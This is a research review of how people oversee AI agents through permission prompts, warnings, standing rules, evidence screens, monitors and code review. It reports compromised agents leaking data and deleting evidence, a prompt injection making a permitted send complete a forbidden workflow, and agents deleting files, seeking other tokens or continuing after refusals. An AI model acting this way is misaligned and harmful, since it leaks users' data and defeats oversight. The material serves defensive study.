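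About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, far more than anyone would meet at work, and people find rare dangers harder to spot. The players also chose to play, and could play more than once. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap between 66.3% and 13.6% came from the warning. Still, the players' success with destructive commands suggests that many people can recognise a blatant threat when they are looking for one. Anthropic's testers may have missed theirs mostly because they were not looking. Threats to credentials seem harder to spot, since players still missed about a third of them.

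### Working with a compromised agent

A permission prompt at least shows the user that there is a decision to make. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied people who got no such signal from the task itself. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and had them do realistic jobs with an agent that an attacker had compromised.

Each participant did three of the nine scenarios. In one, the agent helped choose a job candidate but ranked an applicant too highly. In another, it compared taxi fares and overstated one company's price. Two scenarios involved leaks of private information. An agent that booked appointments and travel put a user's medical details into a flight booking, and an email agent sent personal information to an outsider and then deleted the evidence. None of the scenarios involved stolen credentials.

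After a task, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Those who answered "yes" or "unsure" counted as having perceived the attack, and those who also correctly described how the agent had gone wrong counted as having identified it. Among participants who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% perceived the attack and 2.7% identified it.

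The first measure may overstate how many people noticed the danger, because a person could answer "unsure" after noticing an ordinary mistake. Li and colleagues do not report how people answered after working with an agent that was not compromised, so it is hard to say how often that happened. This means the study, like Anthropic's experiment, lacks a human false alarm rate.

The 8.6% also appears to be a share of tasks, although the paper's summary calls it a share of participants. The paper reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, but that the overall perception rate across all three warnings was 14.1%. If that rate were a share of people, only about 43 would have noticed an attack. A rate of 14.1% per task, however, could easily produce 85 people who noticed at least one attack in three tasks. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for the three warning groups,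 with about 100 people each in one passage but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but on any reading most people noticed no attack.

### Specialists did no better

Participants with advanced technical or coding expertise perceived slightly fewer attacks than the others, whichever warning they saw.

| Warning | When it appeared | Technical specialists | Others | Everyone |
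|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Once, at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| Reminder | Beside every reply | 18.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Alert | When the agent's output was suspicious | 22.2% | 26.5% | 25.0% |

In the scenario where an agent recommended a malicious software package, no specialist who saw only the disclaimer noticed anything wrong, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They think specialists focus on the quality of an agent's output and assume the agent is working properly.

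The differences are small, some groups had fewer than 30 people, and the paper reports no significance test for them, so they are weak evidence that expertise makes people easier to deceive. It is safer to conclude that expertise gave no visible protection. Specialists can defer to an agent even without an attack. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts went along with the agent's randomly chosen preference 86% of the time.

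Before the tasks, about three-quarters of the participants said they felt sure they could spot problems in AI output, but they perceived no more attacks than the rest. People who trusted the agent less during a task did perceive more, 23.2% against 7.0%. Li and colleagues treat low trust as a cause of better detection, but participants rated their trust after seeing the output, so those who had noticed a problem would have reported less trust.

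Participants who reported less trust in AI before the study were also more likely to notice an attack at some point. This is better evidence for the value of scepticism, because the attacks could not have influenced their answers. The difference was modest: those who noticed an attack averaged 3.68 on a five-point trust scale, compared with 3.96 for those who never did.

### Warnings that raised trust

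Only 24% of the people shown the opening disclaimer noticed it, so it had little chance of working. The alert, which appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, was harder to miss because it stopped the work and required an acknowledgement. Even so, three-quarters of the responses in the alert group reported nothing unusual. The share who identified the attack seems to have been 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert, although the paper labels these figures inconsistently.

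The alert helped most when the user could easily check the output. Perception rose from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in a web search. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% with the taxi fares and from 9.3% to 15% with the email agent. Checking a letter for something odd takes a moment. A user may have to search through the mailbox to find out what an email agent has sent, and in this case the agent had deleted its reply.

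Warnings could also make people more trusting. Participants who missed an attack often said their trust in AI had grown, particularly if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One technology professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. A permission prompt could have a similar effect if users assume that software with such a safeguard would not offer them anything dangerous.

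### Noticing a deception and answering a prompt

The results of the two experiments are not directly comparable. Anthropic's testers saw one command and chose whether to approve or refuse it. They only had to refuse, and did not need to know how an attack worked or even that there was one, so some might have refused for an unrelated reason. The participants in Li and colleagues' study had to notice a problem in work that the agent presented as finished, then report it when asked. Those who noticed a problem might still have accepted the work.

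Refusing a command should be the easier task, because the software interrupts the user to show what the agent is about to do. With the email agent, for example, a permission prompt could have shown the recipient and the message before the email was sent. The participant could then have stopped the leak without understanding how the attacker had taken control, but would still have had to read the message and recognise that the personal details in it did not belong there.

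## Do better approval designs help? Standing rules and fuller evidence

Permission prompts interrupt users and often give them little information for making a decision. Two possible improvements are having users write rules before the agent starts, so that they answer fewer prompts later, and showing more evidence in each prompt. Experiments in the second half of 2026 tried both. The rules let more unrequested actions through. People shown fuller evidence stopped more unsafe requests but also refused more legitimate ones.

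### Rules written before the work starts

In August 2026, Yan tested standing rules on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, errands and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were part of what the user had asked for, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven overreached, from an unrequested call to the airport to reading the user's private messages. The study involved no attacker, and none of the actions exposed a credential.

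The first group, of 34 participants, approved or denied every action. For the second group, of 44, a model had sorted the actions beforehand. It could not block any, so it let eight run and sent ten to the participant to decide, including all seven overreach actions. The third group, of 35, set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

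People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% under automated review and 39.6% under participants' own rules. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, participants' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), letting through about 1.4 more overreach actions per person. The gap between participants' own rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

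Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. The later recruitment does not seem to have produced the result, because the gap between rules and per-action approval was 25 points among the 94 usable participants from the first round. However, only 16 of those 94 wrote rules.

The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 per person to 10.9. They saved little time over a single day because writing them took time. Participants with rules spent about 13 seconds less in total, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, since people write the rules only once.

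### Why the rules settled so little

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule gives the user the same prompt they would have seen without a rule.

The seven overreach actions came up 245 times in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 produced approval prompts. Participants approved 133 of these, which account for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

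Broad categories are part of the explanation. A "never" rule on spending would have stopped an unwanted lounge pass but also the ride to the airport, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions across the group. But every action that read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked no required actions. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it. They could not know what requests would come up, and keeping the choice open may have seemed prudent. When prompted, they approved 65% of the requests to read bank transactions and 74% of the requests to read private messages.

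Some participants approved actions similar to ones they had ruled out before the task, when Yan asked them about examples. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to the matching example later saw a prompt for the action because their rule was set to "ask". They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, but the rules they had written did not enforce their first answers.

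When an agent can reach credentials, the protection from a rule such as "ask before opening the folder with my keys" depends entirely on how the user answers during a task, whereas a rule that denies access doesn't depend on the user's answer. Yan suggests that software could show users which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, and could propose narrower rules based on repeated choices, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. Yan also proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action, with the option to undo it later. This is meant for reversible actions, so it would be a poor fit for uploading a key.

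Software could also learn to answer permission prompts for the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a model that predicted people's permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and 94.4% when it was confident. Accuracy here means matching what the user would have chosen. The participants who wrote rules in Yan's experiment approved two-thirds of the overreach prompts, so a perfect predictor of their decisions would have approved the same two-thirds.

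A standing rule also needs software that can recognise which actions it covers. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools by their descriptions and tested it on 120 tools, many deliberately difficult. With a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The experiment with people used categories that Yan had checked by hand, so errors like these would be in addition to the approvals it recorded.

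### Who saw the prompts

Participants with their own rules approved each of the seven overreach actions more often than the other groups did when a prompt appeared.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
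| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All overreach prompts | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Yan treats these rates as exploratory because the groups answered different sets of prompts. The first two groups saw all seven overreach actions. Participants with rules saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category, so the people most opposed to it, who had chosen "never", were not counted. That alone would raise the approval rate.

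But it cannot account for the whole gap. Even if the software had shown participants all 245 overreach actions and they had refused all 46 that their rules handled automatically, they would still have approved 133 (54%), well above the 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action. Having rules in place may have made people feel protected, much as some participants in Li and colleagues' study took a warning as a sign of safety. Yan's experiment did not test that explanation, though participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

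Both groups that saw 10 or 11 prompts approved more overreach than the group that saw 18, so fewer prompts did not make people more careful either. Eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few for approval fatigue to matter.

Approvals in this experiment were not always mistakes. Nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, and someone may want the insurance once it is offered. Yan measured whether people held the agent to their original request, not whether they prevented harm. The participants also had no money or private messages of their own at stake. With a credential, the user's interest is usually clearer, but the danger may be harder to see than a $25 charge.

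### A permitted step in a forbidden sequence

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, so participants could judge it from the description. But sometimes nothing in the requested action itself is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain et al., November 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note containing an indirect prompt injection, which leads it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

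The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is forbidden only because of where the file's contents came from. To see that, the user would have to connect the attachment with a step the agent took earlier and with the restriction they set at the start. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure.

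A credential could leave in the same way. An agent might copy a settings file containing the credential into a folder of diagnostic data, then ask much later to send the folder to a software supplier's support desk. A prompt showing the recipient and the folder's name would look routine. A list of trusted addresses would not stop this either if the supplier is on it.

### Four screens with increasing evidence

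Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 people per version. Each person made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about malicious ones, for 960 decisions in all.

The first screen gave a short description of the action, like a conventional permission prompt. The second added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth reorganised the same facts, quoting the user's restriction at the top and highlighting the relevant earlier steps. Just above the buttons, it stated the combined effect of those steps and the proposed action, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor.

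| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, organised by effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first screen and the last. Approvals of benign requests fell by about six points, and the typical decision took twice as long. People also answered more comprehension questions correctly, 57.1% with the short description and 81.7% with the fourth screen.

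### Better judgement and more refusals

A reviewer can stop more unsafe requests by getting better at recognising them or simply by refusing more often. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish between the two. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures each separately. The last two columns of the table show both measures, calculated from the study's counts.

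The calculation starts with two rates. H is the share of unsafe requests that people denied, and F is the share of benign requests that they denied, which is the false alarm rate. The function z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, lower rates become negative and higher ones positive. The formulas, as Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give them, are:

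d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures sensitivity. It is zero for someone who denies unsafe and benign requests equally often, and it rises as the gap between the two rates grows. The second, c, measures response bias. A positive value means people lean towards approval, and a lower value means they need less evidence before they deny a request.

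With the short description, participants denied 54 of 120 unsafe requests (H = 45.0%) and 10 of 120 benign ones (F = 8.3%). The z values are −0.13 and −1.38, so d′ is about 1.26 and c is about 0.75. With the fourth screen, they denied 91 unsafe requests (75.8%) and 17 benign ones (14.2%). The z values are 0.70 and −1.07, so d′ is about 1.77 and c is about 0.19. Participants were therefore better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones with the fourth screen, and also more inclined to deny requests of both kinds.

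The same formulas can be used to estimate how much each change mattered. If participants had become readier to refuse but no better at judging requests, they would have approved about 33% of the unsafe requests and denied about 21% of the benign ones. If their judgement had improved but they had been no readier to refuse, they would still have approved about 45% of the unsafe requests, and would have denied only 5% of the benign ones. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals therefore came from greater readiness to refuse. Without better judgement, that readiness would have led participants to deny many more benign requests.

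The improvement in judgement (the rise in d′) is also less certain than the fall in c. The rough 95% intervals are about zero to 1.1 for the rise in d′ and 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in c. Both are calculated as if all decisions were independent, but each participant made 12, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how common danger is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for choosing a threshold. Adapted to permission prompts, it is

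β* = (P(benign) ÷ P(unsafe)) × (stakes of a benign request ÷ stakes of an unsafe one)

where β* is how many times likelier the evidence must be if the request is unsafe than if it is benign before the reviewer should refuse. The stakes are the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. In the experiment, half the requests were malicious, so the first factor was 1. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, it is 999. A reviewer should then be far more reluctant to refuse, unless a leak would cost hundreds of times more than an unnecessary refusal. For the key to a production database, it might well.

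If the experiment's rates held for such a job, replacing the first screen with the fourth would raise the chance of stopping the one unsafe request from 45% to 76%. Reviewers would also refuse about 58 more benign requests and, judging by the median times, spend nearly five more hours reading. In practice, they would probably catch fewer unsafe requests than these rates imply, because people miss dangers more often when they are rare and get used to repeated prompts. Testers in the Anthropic experiment saw one dangerous command per session and blocked only 13.6% of them.

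### What the new layout added

Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came before the layout changed. The rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third, as participants received more facts. The fourth screen changed the layout without adding facts and lowered the rate by another 8.3 points, from 39 of 120 to 29 of 120.

That last difference may be due to chance. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The change in d′, from 1.60 to 1.77, is too small to settle the question with 20 people per screen. The evidence that the layout saved time is a little stronger. The median decision was 5.4 seconds faster than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11 seconds).

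Hossain and colleagues also found no sign of help when the danger depended on links between several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The new screen stated the effect of an action without calling it a violation, so the participant still had to compare it with the user's restriction. A study by Benk and Miller gives a reason not to have the screen make that judgment. They had 290 people solve word puzzles, some with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations did not significantly improve overall accuracy or sensitivity, but people needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their threshold was no more stable. A screen that recommended "approve" or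 "deny" could similarly change how often users agree without helping them judge.

### From showing the danger to blocking it

The statements on the fourth screen were correct because the researchers had prepared the scenarios. In ordinary use, software would have to work them out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for this purpose. It records the actions the agent takes, ignoring the agent's description of them, and keeps a history for each file. When the agent creates a file from several others, the monitor treats the new file as possibly containing information from each of them. It can then compare a proposed action with the user's restrictions and return "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

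In a test of 120 forbidden actions, the monitor identified 107. It did better when the action itself was plainly forbidden (95.0%) than when the danger came from a sequence of actions (86.2%). It caught only 20% of the forbidden sequences without a memory of earlier steps, and 37.5% without the user's restrictions.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions directly, with no person involved. One agent, running on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, had carried out unsafe actions in 52 of 120 malicious runs. That fell to 6 when the monitor blocked violations and unknowns. The agent completed 100 of 120 benign tasks, compared with 104 before. This test was separate from the one with volunteers, so the figures are not directly comparable. They do suggest that if software can reliably identify a forbidden sequence, there is little reason to show it to a person who may approve it anyway.

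People may be more useful when the monitor returns "unknown". This could happen often outside a laboratory, because the monitor relies on a complete record of the agent's actions. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor caught only 63.8% of forbidden sequences. Blocking every unknown then reduced benign task completion to 76.7%. A reviewer could allow some of the blocked benign tasks if the screen showed what evidence was missing.

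### Displays that make people surer

More evidence can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check an agent's finished work on the web. In the first study, users asked an agent called Magentic-UI to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts were wrong. The agent's most common error was guessing the price of a youth ticket, which only half of the affected users noticed.

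A second study compared ways to summarise the agent's steps. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and an agent can make mistakes while following a reasonable process.

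Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve employees of a technology company used both this display and the original one to judge answers, half of which were wrong. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, down from 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

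These effects are uncertain because the study had only twelve participants. The interval for the time saving is consistent with no effect, and the interval for false confidence barely rules it out. A likely cause of the false confidence is a row of green check marks for requirements the agent had supposedly met. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so a step it wrongly reported as complete still got a check mark.

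Fuller evidence did not have this effect on Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, whose confidence matched their accuracy better on each successive screen. This may be partly because the screens drew on a trusted record of events instead of the agent's account. The studies also used different tasks and measured confidence differently.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found confidence to be an unreliable guide. Its 36 participants oversaw agents, and their confidence stayed much the same from task to task while their success at finding defects varied widely. They checked the agents' work, but their checks did not turn up the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. *HANSEL* (2026) found that interactive evidence made checking a web agent's work more efficient, but some participants only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps, without examining whether those steps were correct.

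### When to interrupt

A designer also has to decide when to ask for approval. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a problem of saving time. Checking every step takes too long, but if the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the user has to search the whole history to find it.

Errors accumulate quickly over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. For the eight-step shopping task in the study, Zhou and colleagues set p at 87.5%, so the agent would finish without a mistake about 34% of the time. Their model estimates the time needed to confirm a result, find the first error and redo the work from there. It then works backwards from the end of the task to choose the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time.

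They tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the chosen checkpoints reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Checkpoints cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

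The model's objective is wrong for credential leaks because it measures a mistake by the time needed to redo a step, and redoing a step can't undo the sending of a key. Under the model, an agent would also ask for approval less often as it became more reliable, even if its remaining mistakes were disastrous. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy.

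The model also assumes that a user who checks a step will recognise whether it is correct. In the researchers' preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials, although they knew they were there to look for mistakes. A well-timed prompt can help a user stop a leak only if they can recognise it from what the screen shows.

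## How review changes over months of use

The experiments on approval designs used short sessions. Developers who work with agents every day make similar decisions for months, and their habits may change in ways that a short experiment can't detect. GitHub keeps a dated record of every review on a public project, so researchers can follow the same reviewers over time.

### More approvals and fewer comments

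*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The reviews come from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, and cover about seven months of 2025. The agents included GitHub Copilot, Codex, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor.

A reviewer on GitHub can approve a pull request, request changes or only comment, so a low approval rate doesn't mean reviewers rejected the rest. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, and also sorted the reviews into ten equal groups by how many the person had already done.

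| Measure | Early | Late | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Approval rate | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Requests for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenths |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

Approvals rose while inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. The rise in approvals is very unlikely to be due to chance. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change.

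### The comparison with human-written code

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of people's pull requests in the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and people's code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code. The July rate for people's code was 22.2%, but it came from only 207 reviews.

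This is good evidence against general leniency, even if the fall for human-written code was partly noise. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, describes the human rate as having no clear direction, but even a flat rate would rule out a general rise. However, the comparison uses monthly totals and does not follow the same individuals. It also cannot explain why reviewers treated agents differently. They could have approved more of the agents' code because it improved or because they stopped reading it closely.

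### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise: reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code was good, they had too much to review, or they became habituated and checked less.

The longer wait for a review may reflect a growing workload, but this explanation has little direct support. The 13.5 hours run from when the pull request opens, so they include any time before a reviewer looked at it. Yu and colleagues found almost no link between how long a review took and whether it ended in approval, and they did not measure how many requests each reviewer had waiting.

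Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate stayed steady wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that reviewers who had come to trust the agents for good reason would approve more but inspect the code just as carefully.

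Fewer comments are weaker evidence of careless review than they seem, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on, however carefully they read. It can also be reasonable to check a reliable contributor's work less closely. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* found that the comments reviewers did write were as long and as technically specific late in the period as early on. This suggests that reviewers had not slipped into writing "looks good" on everything, though they may still have examined fewer lines.

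### Why code quality matters

The study did not measure the quality of the agents' code, so it cannot show whether the agents had earned this trust. The median size of their pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers were not just getting smaller changes, but the changes may have contained fewer mistakes over time.

Reviewers who had worked with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin, by about nine or ten percentage points each. This suggests that the reviewers changed, since three companies' products are unlikely to have improved at the same pace. However, the evidence comes from few reviewers, and their approval of Cursor's code appeared to fall.

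*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that the share of Devin's pull requests that projects accepted rose from about 60% to 80%, while the rates for Codex and Copilot stayed level. Devin may have improved, but acceptance also depends on reviewers' standards.

Outcomes after merging are a better guide, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), which also used AIDev, found that 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). On this evidence, reviewers had no good reason to trust agents more than people.

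Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for signs that maintainers had undone a change within 90 days. Such signs appeared for 11.5% of changes by people, 6.1% by Codex, 12.5% by Copilot and 14.5% by Devin. The difference between Copilot and people was not statistically significant. Reviewers may therefore have had better reason to trust Codex than Devin. Yet Yu and colleagues found that approval rose most among Copilot's reviewers, by 9.1 points, and by only 1.8 points among the much smaller group who reviewed Codex.

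Kraishan also searched the added code for text that looked like a credential. Such text appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's, so agents were not generally worse at keeping secrets out of code. Claude Code's rate was 3.3%, but that is only about eight of its 241 pull requests analysed.

Reviewers may also overlook some faults. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents duplicated existing code more than people did, but reviewers responded to the agents' pull requests with fewer negative emotions.

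None of these studies shows whether the code a reviewer approved got better or worse as that reviewer gained experience. If later approvals needed more fixes than early ones, it would be hard to argue that the agents had earned the reviewers' trust. Without that comparison, it remains possible that reviewers started out too suspicious of agents and corrected themselves. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's requests, but if the trust was earned, rotation would waste the judgement that experienced reviewers had built up.

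### How practitioners explain their approvals

Practitioners' accounts include all three explanations. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. In the interviews, one person "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another had three hours to deliver something and did not plan to read any of the code. Others said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. These are self-reports, and the researchers think the 33.6% is probably too low.

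Fewer than half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. Many relied on a few cues, with 76.6% taking more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% over requests they did not expect.

Such cues offer little protection against a leak, because nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, and an agent needs only read access to obtain a key.

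Respondents also named things they would never allow:

| Request | Share who would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Administrator (root) access | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

Some interviewees specifically ruled out access to passwords, credentials and tokens. Yet many people who rule this out are relaxed about read requests, the type most likely to give an agent that access. Only 50.5% said they set limits on what an agent could do before it started.

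Even a refusal may not have the effect the user intended. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. For example, a user who stops an agent from opening a password file may also want it to abandon any plan that needs the password.

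They also warn developers against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone may approve the same type of command 50 times because they want it to run, are tired, or have a deadline coming up. A system that learned from those approvals could permanently allow commands that the person approved only because they were tired.

### Prompts switched off and prompts that explain too little

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses 290 reports to show how weak human review can lead to damage. The reports cover February 2024 to March 2026 and come from bug reports, forums, social media, blogs and a vulnerability database. Of the 105 cases in which weak review played a part, 74 involved just actions that the user had let run automatically, 25 involved just uninformative approval prompts, and only six involved both.

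A clearer prompt would not have helped the users in the 74 cases. They may need fewer interruptions, or limits that stay in force when prompts are off. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In the other 25 cases, the user still saw a request but could not tell from it what would happen. In one example, Codex asked to run a dense line of shell code to replace a single word in a file outside the project. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about that type of editing command, so a request that is hard to read can lead users to turn off later warnings.

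The researchers found that the harness contributed to 218 of the reports and the model to 168, and many cases had several causes. People were not the most common point of failure, and the reports show that a user's careless approval is usually only one part of what went wrong. The sample can't show how often agents cause damage, because people are more likely to report a dramatic loss than an uneventful session.

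### Fewer approvals but more interruptions

Users can switch off approval prompts and still keep control of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the period between Claude starting work and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

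There is a good case for that strategy. A person who answers dozens of prompts sees the task in fragments, while someone following the whole may notice that the agent has misunderstood the goal. They could also catch a series of steps that look harmless individually but are forbidden in combination. Most software mistakes are easy to correct, since a developer can test the code and restore an earlier version. Claude classified only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls from Anthropic's customers as apparently irreversible. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

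However, the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer supervision. Users who turn prompts off can no longer correct Claude by refusing a request, so they have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions are presumably more enthusiastic than those who gave up after ten, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

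The reasons for interrupting also had little to do with security. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The other three of the top five reasons were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have stopped a dangerous action, but Anthropic doesn't count those separately.

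Claude also stopped on its own, and 12% of those stops were to ask for missing credentials or access. The agent that searched for another token after a login error should have done the same. This safeguard doesn't require anyone to be watching, but it depends on the model to stop and ask.

### What an interruption cannot undo

Interrupting an agent works as supervision when its mistakes take time to do damage or the user can reverse them. A leaked credential meets neither condition, because an agent can send a key in a single request and stopping the agent afterwards does not retrieve the key. The owner can replace the key, but only after learning that it has leaked. Claude Code's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away briefly could miss the leak.

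A watchful user might stop the agent after it opens a file containing a key and before it sends anything, but this takes constant attention, which many people do not give. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring (respondents could choose both). One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring, and their most visible form of oversight was reviewing finished work.

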